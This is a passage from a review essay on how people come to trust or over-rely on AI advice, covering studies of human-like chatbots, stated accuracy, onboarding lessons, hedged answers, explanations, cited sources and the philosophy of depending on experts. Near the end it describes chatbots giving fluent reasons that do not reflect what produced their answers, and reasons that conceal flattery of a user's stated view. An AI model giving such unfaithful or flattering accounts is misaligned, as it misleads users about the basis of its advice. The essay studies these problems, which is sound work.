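The link with intelligence calls for caution because the researchers measured beliefs and did not change them. People who already knew that ChatGPT was good at factual questions may have rated it as intelligent for that reason. Following a source one thinks knowledgeable is also not much of a social response, since people would do the same with an encyclopedia. The result does suggest that the name and voice of Waytz's car may have raised trust by making the car seem more capable rather than more like a person.

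Feelings are also of little use in answering the question about populations. Colombatto and colleagues point out that a capacity for emotion might matter more when the advice is about a relationship or mental health. Someone deciding whether to forgive a friend could reasonably want an adviser that knows what being hurt is like, and might give more weight to advice from a chatbot that seems to know. Kadambi and colleagues' participants found the chatbot more human-like on personal topics but did not trust it more. Neither experiment tested whether people take personal advice from a machine that appears to feel.

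Experiments that change how people think about a chatbot give better evidence of cause and effect. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found, in an experiment with 470 people, that describing language models as companions changed the capacities people attributed to them. Stone compared news stories that described the models in human terms with stories that described them as computation, and found no effect. Both results may hold, since being offered a companion may change a person's view more than reading a metaphor in a news story. Stone's result also comes from a short conference abstract. Even if a description changes how people see a model, Colombatto and colleagues' results suggest it would have to change beliefs about intelligence to affect advice-taking, whereas people associate companions with feelings.

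### Where behaviour changes

There is good evidence that human-likeness changes some behaviour. People are polite to computers, hesitate to switch off or strike a robot, and in some experiments have confided in a chatbot as readily as in a person. Kadambi and colleagues warn that users who regard an AI as a friend may share more personal information with it, although that information goes to a company. In all these cases people treat the machine as a social partner, as its face or manner encourages them to do.

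Taking a machine's advice is a different decision from saying you trust it, because people usually have some view of whether the advice is right. Kulms and Kopp found that human-likeness was associated with stated trust but not with advice-taking, and Colombatto and colleagues found the same for attributed consciousness. Both studies used tasks with right answers and little at stake. Alipour and colleagues mention older work in which human features did raise compliance, so human-likeness may affect behaviour in some settings, though probably less than it affects trust ratings.

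Cues that make a machine seem capable may be the exception, and in chatbots they are hard to separate from human-likeness. Fluent, well-organized answers make a chatbot seem both more human and more knowledgeable. Removing its name and small talk would leave that impression mostly intact.

The effect of human-likeness in emergencies is also an open question. People who can't judge the advice have to go by something else, and a calm human voice might influence them more than it did in a quiz about populations. Researchers could test this by repeating an evacuation like Robinette's, or a simulated attack like the one Holbrook and colleagues built, with half of the participants getting a plain robot and the other half a human-like one that gives the same bad directions.

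## Does knowing a system's limits lead to better-placed trust?

A machine's looks and manner are poor clues to when it will fail, so it seems better to tell people about its limits directly. A user can know that a system makes mistakes, how often, or in which cases. Some of this knowledge is much more useful than the rest for deciding whether to accept a particular answer.

Suppose a program identifies plants from photographs and is right 90% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time on seedlings, which anyone can recognize as seedlings. Out of 100 photographs, 10 show seedlings. The program gets 5 of those right, and 85 of the other 90. A gardener working alone correctly identifies 80% of the plants in each group.

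| What the gardener knows about the program | What the gardener does | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ignores it | 80 |
| It makes mistakes | Overrules it on 10 photographs chosen at random | 89 |
| It is right 90% of the time | Always follows it | 90 |
| It is right only half the time on seedlings | Overrules it on the 10 seedlings | 93 |

The gardener can judge from the average accuracy whether the program is worth using. If it were 70%, the gardener would do better alone. But the same 90% applies to every answer, so it doesn't help the gardener decide which answers to reject. A warning without an accuracy figure is even less useful, because it doesn't help the gardener judge whether the program is more accurate than they are.

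Knowing the weak spot also helps people decide how long to spend checking each answer. If a check catches half of all errors and each missed error wastes 100 minutes, as in the earlier example, a check is worth up to 25 minutes for a seedling and less than 3 minutes for anything else. Someone who knew only the average error rate would spend up to 5 minutes on any answer.

### Warnings and stated accuracy

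Chatbot developers caution users against accepting answers uncritically, but there is little evidence that such general warnings help. Even training about automation bias only partly protected Skitka and colleagues' participants against it. Telling people how accurate a system is gives them more information than a warning does, but it can also mislead them.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people online to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. One group worked alone. A second saw answers from an AI and read that it was 90% accurate. The researchers had prepared these answers so that the AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only 3 of 10 items from two types it was weak on. A third group saw the same answers and, on those ten items, also read how badly the AI did on that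 type.

People who were told only that the AI was 90% accurate did not score significantly higher overall than people without AI on any of the three tasks. On a pair of similar woodpeckers, where the AI was right one time in five, they did worse than people without it. People who read about this weakness avoided this drop in performance. The 90% figure was too high for the items these people saw (the AI got 73% of them right), so the experiment is a harsh test of whether stating an AI's accuracy helps. But a developer's figure can be just as misleading to a user whose cases are harder than those in the developer's test.

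Descriptions of the weak spots worked less well on the other tasks. People given them did better than people without AI on reviews and birds, but they did not score significantly higher overall on any of these tasks than people who knew only the 90% figure. In the review task, one description gave the AI's accuracy as 20% on reviews with more than three exclamation marks. A review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who took this literally could have scored 80% on those reviews by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. But the descriptions did not significantly improve people's scores on those reviews. Each group had only about 22 people, who saw five such reviews each, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain. Still, people seem not to have worked out how to use the 20% figure.

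Seeing a system's mistakes might correct an accuracy figure that is too high. Cabrera and colleagues cite a study by Yin and colleagues (2019) that compared stated with observed accuracy, and report that people agreed slightly less with an AI when they observed it to be less accurate. Observed accuracy is better evidence than a stated figure, but it still shows only how often the system fails.

### Learning a pattern of errors

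Some people can discover where a system fails by using it, if its errors follow a simple pattern. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Online workers could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button to get the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right judgement, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for pressing the button. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

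The workers couldn't judge the objects themselves, so their own skill didn't affect the results. They could do well only by learning when Marvin failed, and they found out after each choice whether it had been right. In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. One worker first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and after about 45 objects worked out that the colour didn't matter. On average, workers came closer to the best possible score as they played.

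Workers learned less when Marvin's errors followed a more complicated rule, such as "red squares or small circles", and when the objects had more features to keep track of. They still improved when Marvin was sometimes right about objects that fit the rule, as long as it made no errors on the other objects. When it also failed on 15% of the other objects, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed near 50%.

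That last result may partly reflect the payments. With no stray errors, accepting Marvin's judgement outside the weak spot earned 4 cents each time. With 15% stray errors, it earned 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so a worker who stopped trusting Marvin altogether gave up very little. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, to remove people who were not making an effort. But people who tried and failed to find the pattern would also score low, so the remaining results probably make learning look easier than it was.

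Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should sometimes prefer a slightly less accurate system if its errors are easier to predict. In the plant example, a program that was right 91% of the time but made random errors would give the gardener at most 91 right answers by this method, while the less accurate program would give 93.

People who know what makes a system fail can sometimes prevent the failure, as well as reject the system's answers. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers had planted failures in the AI players. One AI stopped fighting if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could draw enemies out of that corner before switching the AI on.

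### Lessons in when to use the AI

Most systems' errors are less regular than Marvin's, and users may never find out which answers were wrong. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to find the patterns for users. Their program searched past cases for groups in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. New users then had a short lesson on each group, in which they judged an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read the group's description with advice on whether to use the AI in such cases.

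The researchers tested these lessons on people looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Everyone first received a card listing the average accuracy of the AI (78%) and of people (72%), along with the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image. People who had the card but no lessons got 77.2% right with the AI's help, about the same as the 78.5% they got without it. People who also took the lessons got 82.6% right, more than the 79.0% the AI got alone.

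The card's accuracy breakdown was probably of little use because people had to know what they were trying to find out before they could apply it. The AI was 62% accurate on images with one to four traffic lights and 86% accurate on images with none. Someone who can't tell whether a blurred photograph contains a traffic light doesn't know which figure applies. Other categories on the card, such as daytime or overcast scenes, were easier to recognize, but the AI's accuracy on them was close to its average.

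It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. Another group practised on examples with feedback but got no descriptions, and scored 80.4%. This was not significantly better than people without lessons, which Mozannar and colleagues take as a sign that the full lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But with about 50 people in each group, the 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of lesson could easily be due to chance.

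The lessons made no difference in a second experiment, where people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. Participants scored 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. The AI scored about 20 points higher than people working alone, so they had fewer chances to improve on its answers. Mozannar and colleagues add that the AI often expressed uncertainty in its explanations, so people may already have known when to be careful.

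After the lessons in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), an earlier study by the same group, only about half of the participants could correctly say where the AI went wrong. That half did better on the task, though they may also have been more attentive.

What users learn about a system can also go out of date when the system is updated. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues report that an update can make a system more accurate and still lower the performance of the people using it, if it introduces errors where they had learned to trust the system. A gardener who had learned about the seedlings would be caught out by a new version that handled seedlings well but failed on ferns.

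### When the system says it is unsure

People can ask a chatbot about almost anything, so no short course could cover all its weaknesses. The chatbot could instead mark individual answers as doubtful. A language model produces probabilities as it generates an answer, and researchers can use these to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, but users normally see only the text.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared language models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. In their experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one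 about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who saw the models' usual explanations rated the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This is partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to chatbots doing better would naturally guess too high. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

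Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at this. Wording also had a strong effect. People gave the lowest ratings to answers that began with "I am not sure", higher ratings to those that began with "I am somewhat sure", and the highest to those that began with "I am sure".

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a simulated trivia task to measure how often people relied on an answer after many such phrases. The rate was 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". It was 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" but 92% after "I'm quite sure it's", though the two phrases seem nearly equivalent. The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

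Hedging is useful only if it leads people to reject more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this by having people answer medical questions with help from a language model. When the model's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

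Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They had shown people answers with every level of stated certainty, and afterwards kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's probability. These ratings were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose hedges consistently matched its confidence. With practice, people might learn to use such hedges better, or they might start to ignore them.

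Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the models better, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They had little knowledge of their own to fall back on. Suppose a question has four options and the model's choice is 40% likely to be right. Someone who knows nothing about the subject has a 20% chance with any of the others, so should still follow the model. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user has a better alternative, such as their own knowledge, another source or the option of not answering. The gardener in the earlier example gained from overruling the program because the gardener was better at identifying seedlings.

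Even a perfectly worded hedge could be only as informative as the model's confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that language models are much better at estimating their average error rate than at identifying which of their answers are wrong. In the studies it reviews, models' confidence scores were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in about 70% to 85% of pairs on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. A chatbot that hedged instead of withholding answers would face the same trade-off, because users who ignored every hedged answer would lose much good advice.

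### Does AI literacy help?

Studies of AI literacy give mixed evidence on whether knowing more about AI in general protects people from trusting it too much. Tully and colleagues (2025) found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to using it, which they attribute to a tendency to see it as magical. Fernandes and colleagues found that among people solving logic problems with help from an AI, those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately.

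These findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Someone who knows little about AI may be eager to use it for everything, while someone who knows a lot may choose their uses carefully and still overestimate how well they did. Both results are correlations, so they can't show what would happen if people learned more. Neither outcome measures appropriate reliance. A person can be keen to use a chatbot and still reject its wrong answers, or misjudge their final score after making sensible choices about which answers to accept.

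AI literacy also consists largely of knowing how AI systems work, which is different from knowing when a particular one fails. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* describes a large online study in which people played a game with an AI partner. The players who won more often also had better estimates of the AI's abilities. The paper argues that people have to study how the system behaves as well as understand the underlying technology. A course like the one the doctors in Pakistan took, for example, can't teach a doctor which of a chatbot's recommendations contain errors.

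Feeling knowledgeable about the subject doesn't seem to help much either. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on questions in each topic. Those who expected to get more than half right were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than those who expected to do worse.

Cadario and colleagues (2021) found that people believe they understand a human doctor's reasoning better than an algorithm's, and that this belief is partly an illusion. When people had to explain how each reached a decision, they became less sure that they understood either, and their confidence fell more for the doctor. Some reluctance to use medical algorithms may therefore come from overestimating how well we understand doctors. Correcting the illusion would remove a bad reason for preferring the doctor, but it wouldn't show people when the algorithm is likely to be wrong.

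### Showing people where a robot fails

In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) propose that people should learn a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. In structured first sessions, which they call "capability onboarding", users would experience both what the robot does well and the conditions under which it fails. Pagliarani and colleagues note that drivers of partly automated cars currently learn what the car can't do by watching it fail on their first few drives.

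Users may not distinguish between a robot's functions when deciding how much to trust it, which Lee and See call a lack of specificity. For example, a user who has seen a robot grasp objects reliably may assume that it can also hand over a cup safely. A first session could help prevent this mistake by including handovers that go wrong, such as when the person reaches too early.

Pagliarani and colleagues made this proposal in a position paper and did not test it. They cite work on robots that use movement to show what they cannot do, and work on showing people the situations in which a robot is likely to fail. They also cite an experiment by Paepcke and Takayama (2010), in which people with low expectations of a robot were less disappointed and rated it more favourably than people with high expectations. This gives companies a reason not to oversell their robots, but it does not show that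 low expectations help people know when to step in.

The closest evidence comes from the lessons and descriptions for screen-based AI, which helped on some tasks but not others. It may be easier to teach people about robots, because many physical limits are simple and visible. A rule like "it drops wet glasses" is similar to the patterns Bansal's workers learned, and users can tell that a glass is wet before they hand it over. But a robot controlled by a large neural network may also fail in ways that fit no simple rule, in which case a first session could give people false confidence about everything the session didn't cover.

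That people followed Robinette's robot after seeing it fail is only weak evidence against capability onboarding, because nothing had shown them how well the robot would perform in a fire, which onboarding is supposed to do. But a few people apparently followed it even towards the dark, blocked room, so recognizing a bad situation may not always be enough to stop people from following a robot.

Pagliarani and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between what users think a robot can do and what it can actually do, and how often users intervene or avoid it unnecessarily. A trial could give one group a first session that includes failures and another group an equally long one without failures. If the proposal is right, the first group should step in more often when the robot is about to fail, and no more often when it isn't. The trial would have to last for weeks or months, because Pagliarani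 and colleagues worry most about users who, after many uneventful handovers, no longer expect the robot to drop anything.

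## Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

Someone who knows a system's weak spots still has to judge each new answer. Explanations are meant to help with this, and developers have long hoped that a bad reason would reveal a bad answer. In most experiments, however, people who see explanations accept at least as much wrong advice as people who don't, and often more. Explanations have reduced overreliance mainly when they made errors easy to spot.

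### Highlights, examples and written reasons

Feature-based explanations show which parts of the input most influenced the answer. If a program estimates the price of a used car, for example, separate software can vary the mileage, age or brand and record how much the estimate changes. The software highlights the influential words in a text or the influential areas of a photograph.

Example-based explanations show similar cases from the data the program learned from. When a neural network names the bird in a photograph, software can compare the numbers in one of the network's last layers with those for each training photograph and show the closest matches.

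Language models write out reasons for their answers in sentences, usually without being asked.

Suppose a program reads a psychologist's biography, labels her a surgeon, and highlights "patients" and "hospital" to explain its choice. A reader who notices that these words fit several professions might reject the label. If explanations generally worked like this, people who saw them would accept more right advice and less wrong advice, but if explanations only make advice more persuasive, people will accept more of both.

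### Medical students and explained diagnoses

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students in China 15 written cases each. For each case, students divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice generated by ChatGPT-4o, and divided the points again. They earned more for putting points on the right diagnosis. The advice was right about 73% of the time. A random half of the students also saw the clinical reasons for the advice, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white blood cell count.

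According to the paper's summary, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The effects are somewhat larger in the detailed results, where explanations raised the average share of points on the right diagnosis from 87.4 to 93.7 with right advice and lowered it from 14.3 to 9.4 with wrong advice. In both sets of figures, explanations improved overall accuracy by 2 or 3 points because the advice was usually right. If the effects stayed the same size, explanations would improve average accuracy for any adviser that was right more than about half the time.

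To see whether the students also became better at telling good advice from bad, we have to look at the cases where their first diagnosis differed from the advice.

| First diagnosis | Advice | Final points on the right diagnosis, no explanation | Final points, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |

These rows correspond roughly to relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Explanations raised AI reliance by 13.8 points and lowered self-reliance by 14.4, so their sum hardly changed (110.3 without explanations and 109.7 with them). The students moved further towards the advice when it was explained, but they were no better at deciding when to do so.

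Khanna and colleagues also used how far the students moved towards the advice to calculate how reliable they must have thought it was. Without explanations, the students treated right advice as if its source were 84% accurate and wrong advice as if its source were 76% accurate. With explanations, the figures were 88% and 79%. The students therefore overrated the AI even without explanations, and explanations made them overrate it more.

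When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw the advice as a set of probabilities, and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single diagnosis. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a convincing explanation can cancel some of the benefit of telling people that an answer is uncertain.

### Examples can mislead because they are good

Highlights and examples did no better in an experiment on identifying birds. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, had 274 people name the species in 12 photographs, see a program's answer, and decide whether to change their own. The program was right about seven of them. People who saw only its answers got 66.9% of their final answers right. Those who also saw explanations got between 63.4% and 65.5% right, depending on the kind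 of explanation.

| What came with the advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Excess of the sum over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Highlighted areas | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Two similar photographs | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Similar photographs with highlights | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

As before, the excess over 1 is a rough measure of discernment. None of the explanations raised it, and the differences between the groups are small enough that chance could explain them.

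The examples changed people's answers, although this is usually described as a null result. People who saw examples abandoned significantly more of their right answers for wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. They also tended to correct more of their errors, but that gain was statistically significant only when the comparison group included people who saw highlights.

In another part of the experiment, people had to guess the program's answer to new photographs from the explanation alone. When the program was wrong, people who saw good examples guessed its answer correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw good highlights. So examples helped people predict the program's answer, but not judge whether it was right. A likely reason is that a program that confuses two similar species will show photographs of the wrong one, and the resemblance that misled the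 program can also mislead the user.

### Do explanations make people trust the program more?

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, propose a reason why explanations are persuasive. They had 200 people judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from a program that the researchers had set to be wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the program, and they rated it as more transparent than the others did. People who rated the program as more transparent also rated it as more competent and gave it more of the responsibility for the outcome. Those who rated it as more competent were more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one, as were those who gave it more responsibility.

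Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can increase overreliance by raising trust and shifting responsibility to the AI. The evidence is indirect. The researchers randomly assigned people to see explanations, but they couldn't randomize whether people found the program transparent, and someone who already trusted the program might have rated its reasoning as clear because of that trust. Seeing explanations correlated at only about 0.10 with trust, and the same with shifting responsibility to the AI. In a sample of 200, chance alone would produce a correlation that large about one time in six.

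Among people who found the program equally competent and responsible, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer right answers. Transparency may therefore help people catch errors but also make them less inclined to look for any. The link with responsibility is worth testing further, because someone who thinks a mistake would be the program's fault has less reason to check.

### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

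*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations with 308 people. Participants answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. The answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

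| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Many participants would have given the same wrong answer without any help, so these percentages are not rates of overreliance. The differences between the rows still show the effects of explanations and sources.

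Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two increases. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask follow-up questions, which might have exposed errors. When a wrong answer came with no explanation or sources, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

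Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, as explanations were supposed to do. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers. People opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a source got only 37% of the questions right, though that was more than the 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. Opening a source may not explain the difference, because people who open sources may be more careful anyway.

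The sources were also all real and tended to be accurate, whereas chatbots sometimes cite pages that do not exist or do not support their claims. Such citations could make a wrong answer look better supported.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share just under half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

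The contradictions probably helped, since some participants mentioned noticing them. But the researchers did not assign contradictions at random. They arose in the explanations for three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. People also still accepted about seven in ten answers whose explanations contradicted them.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

Explanations might still reduce overreliance, despite these results. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that earlier experiments mostly used explanations that were no easier to check than the task was to do. If an AI answers a question about a passage and explains its answer in another paragraph, checking the explanation may take as much effort as answering the question. People then gain little from the explanation,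 and many will accept the answer without checking.

On this view, people weigh effort against reward, so an explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task. The researchers tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 people. A simulated AI recommended an exit, sometimes with an explanation, and participants then chose one.

Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes a study in which some participants got explanations as turn-by-turn directions in words, while others saw the AI's route drawn on the maze in red. In easier versions, the red line either stopped where the route hit a wall or turned blue beyond it.

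The written directions did not reduce overreliance at any difficulty level, because following them took about as much work as solving the maze. Drawn routes that showed where the AI had crossed a wall reduced overreliance, especially in the hardest mazes, and the two-colour version worked best. The drawn routes made no difference in easy mazes, where people could find the exit themselves with little effort.

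The comparison between words and drawings is good evidence for the argument because both can describe the same route, and the drawing mainly makes a mistake quicker to find. The colour change goes further by showing where the mistake is, which few real systems could do. People also overrelied less when a right answer earned them a larger bonus. In another study, participants were willing to give up more pay for the AI's help when the maze was harder or the explanation was simpler.

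When an explanation is a drawn route, anyone can check it by following the line from the entrance and seeing whether it crosses a wall. If the line reaches the exit without crossing one, the AI's answer is right, however the AI found it. If it crosses a wall, the answer could still be right, since another route might lead to that exit, but the AI has given no good reason to believe it.

A highlighted word in a hotel review is different, because even if "luxury" did lead a program to label the review as fake, that doesn't tell the reader whether it is fake. The medical students faced a similar problem. They could easily confirm that the patient had the symptoms listed in the explanation, but that didn't settle which disease the patient had, because the same symptoms may fit several diseases.

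A quoted passage helps people check an answer, though less conclusively than tracing a path through a maze. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is legal to collect rainwater in Colorado, one of the questions Kim and colleagues used in a smaller study. If the chatbot quotes the relevant sentence of the law and links to the exact paragraph, the user can check the answer against it in seconds. With only a link to the whole law, the user would have to find the paragraph first. But even an accurate quotation can leave out an exception two paragraphs later.

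Few participants opened Theta's sources, which fits this account. They spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they did not. Their pay did not depend on how many answers they got right, so checking took longer without earning them more.

### Easy to check, or possible to check?

Mazes are a favourable test because anyone can find the right answer with enough effort. But many real decisions are hard because the evidence supports more than one answer. A radiologist may understand everything visible in a scan and still be unsure whether a shadow is a tumour.

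In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) had 200 people read short biographies and choose each subject's profession from a list of five, with advice from a program. For half of the participants, the program also highlighted the words that had counted most for and against its answer. The researchers rated a biography as easy if most people chose the same profession without help, and hard if people's choices were divided.

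Highlights made people less likely to agree with wrong advice about easy biographies. The benefit shrank as the biographies became harder, and for the hardest ones, people who saw highlights agreed with wrong advice slightly more often than people who didn't. This pattern is tentative because it was statistically significant for agreement with wrong advice but not for accuracy, and the experiment had only 14 biographies on which the program was wrong.

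Explanations helped with hard mazes in one experiment and easy biographies in the other. The rule given earlier, that checking is worthwhile when the effort is less than (1 − p) × d × L, suggests how these seemingly contradictory results could both be true. A drawn route makes a hard maze much easier to check. With an ambiguous biography, the reader can look over the highlighted words quickly but is unlikely to catch an error, because there is no clear answer to compare them with.

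An explanation therefore needs to let people check advice with little effort and recognize errors when they do. This is discouraging for many uses developers have in mind, because people most want help with decisions they can't make confidently themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanations for such decisions should offer relevant knowledge, such as references to medical literature, instead of showing how the program works. Designers could also withhold the answer and give only part of the reasoning, or present a case against the answer.

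### Reasons that do not report what produced the answer

A chatbot's written reasons look like an account of how it reached its answer. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine believed its responses at least partly showed how it had reached its answers. The step-by-step layout of its answers to maths questions persuaded some of them, and its citations persuaded others. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly rejected the idea.

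Those three had good reason to, since a chatbot's explanation is just more of the model's output. In the responses collected for Theta, the answer generally came before the reasons. The model was then continuing text that already contained the answer, so it could produce reasons that fit the answer even if other things had led to it. When a model writes its reasoning first, that reasoning can affect the answer, but so can anything else in the conversation, and the written reasoning can leave that out.

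To prepare Theta's responses for their 2025 experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o why the right answer to each of 12 questions was correct, and separately why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph supporting each. The researchers made only small edits, and they report that the results resembled what ChatGPT wrote when they simply asked it the question.

The researchers supplied the wrong answers, but a participant who read one of the paragraphs saw facts about population or anatomy that seemed to lead to the conclusion. Nine of the 12 paragraphs defending wrong answers didn't contradict themselves. So a fluent, consistent explanation can accompany an answer that had a different origin. The researchers were preparing materials, not testing how often chatbots misreport their reasons, and people don't normally tell a chatbot which answer to defend. But Kim and colleagues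 cite several studies that found that language models' explanations often don't reflect what produced their answers.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer. A valid route through a maze shows that the AI chose the right exit, even if the choice was a guess, and a mathematical proof can be checked however the model came up with it. Users can also check the facts an explanation gives. If a chatbot says that Brazil has 213 million people, the user can look that up without knowing anything about the model.

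A chatbot's stated reasons may not be what led to its answer, which matters when the user treats them as evidence that the chatbot considered the question carefully. When a doctor honestly says that she suspects appendicitis because of where the pain is, the patient learns something about the symptom and also that the doctor took it into account. If the pain had been somewhere else, she might have reached another diagnosis. A chatbot that writes the same sentence might have given the same diagnosis wherever the pain was. Similarly, an applicant refused a loan "because of low income" may earn more the next year and be refused again, if income was not what led to the refusal.

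Reasons of this kind can also hide flattery. If a chatbot adopts a view that the user has mentioned, its explanation will probably discuss the subject without mentioning the user's opinion. The argument then looks independent, though the chatbot may have made it only because the user had already stated the conclusion.

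## Can it be reasonable to follow advice one cannot understand?

When a machine gives no reasons, or gives reasons that may have played no part in its answer, people who follow it have little to judge it by except its record. Philosophers disagree about whether a record is enough, and an invented case makes their positions easier to compare. A program examines chest X-rays and answers "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". In a test on 1,000 patients, it diagnosed 920 correctly, while doctors reading the same X-rays diagnosed 860 correctly. Nobody, including the engineers who built it, knows which features of an X-ray determine the program's answer.

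### Depending on experts

The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that most of what anyone believes rests on other people's evidence. For example, he believes that smoking causes lung cancer without having the studies that support it. He could look into any one of his beliefs, but he doesn't have time to look into all of them.

Hardwig argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, even if the layperson cannot gather, judge or understand the expert's evidence. He considers this belief rational, because otherwise people would become less rational as their society learned more. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. Hardwig even holds that a patient should not read up on an illness and then make their own diagnosis.

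Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, who sorted through millions of pictures to find 47 events involving short-lived particles. Many of them would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

So following advice one can't understand is not in itself a fault. But Hardwig also says that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. A specialist who diagnoses pneumonia has evidence such as a shadow on the chest image and the patient's fever. When the program makes the same diagnosis, the people who tested it have evidence that it is usually right, but perhaps nobody has evidence about this patient's lungs.

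How much this matters depends on what counts as evidence. Hardwig denies that an expert's opinion is evidence for a claim, because learning that an expert has evidence does not strengthen the case for the claim. That seems too strict from the layperson's point of view. Suppose half of the patients in the test had pneumonia, and the program was 92% accurate on both the sick and the healthy. For someone who knows only this, the answer "pneumonia" raises the probability of the disease from 50% to 92%. Hardwig accepts that the dispute depends on delicate questions about the concept of evidence. If a reliable source's answer counts as evidence, the program can provide evidence without having reasons of its own.

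### A tested record

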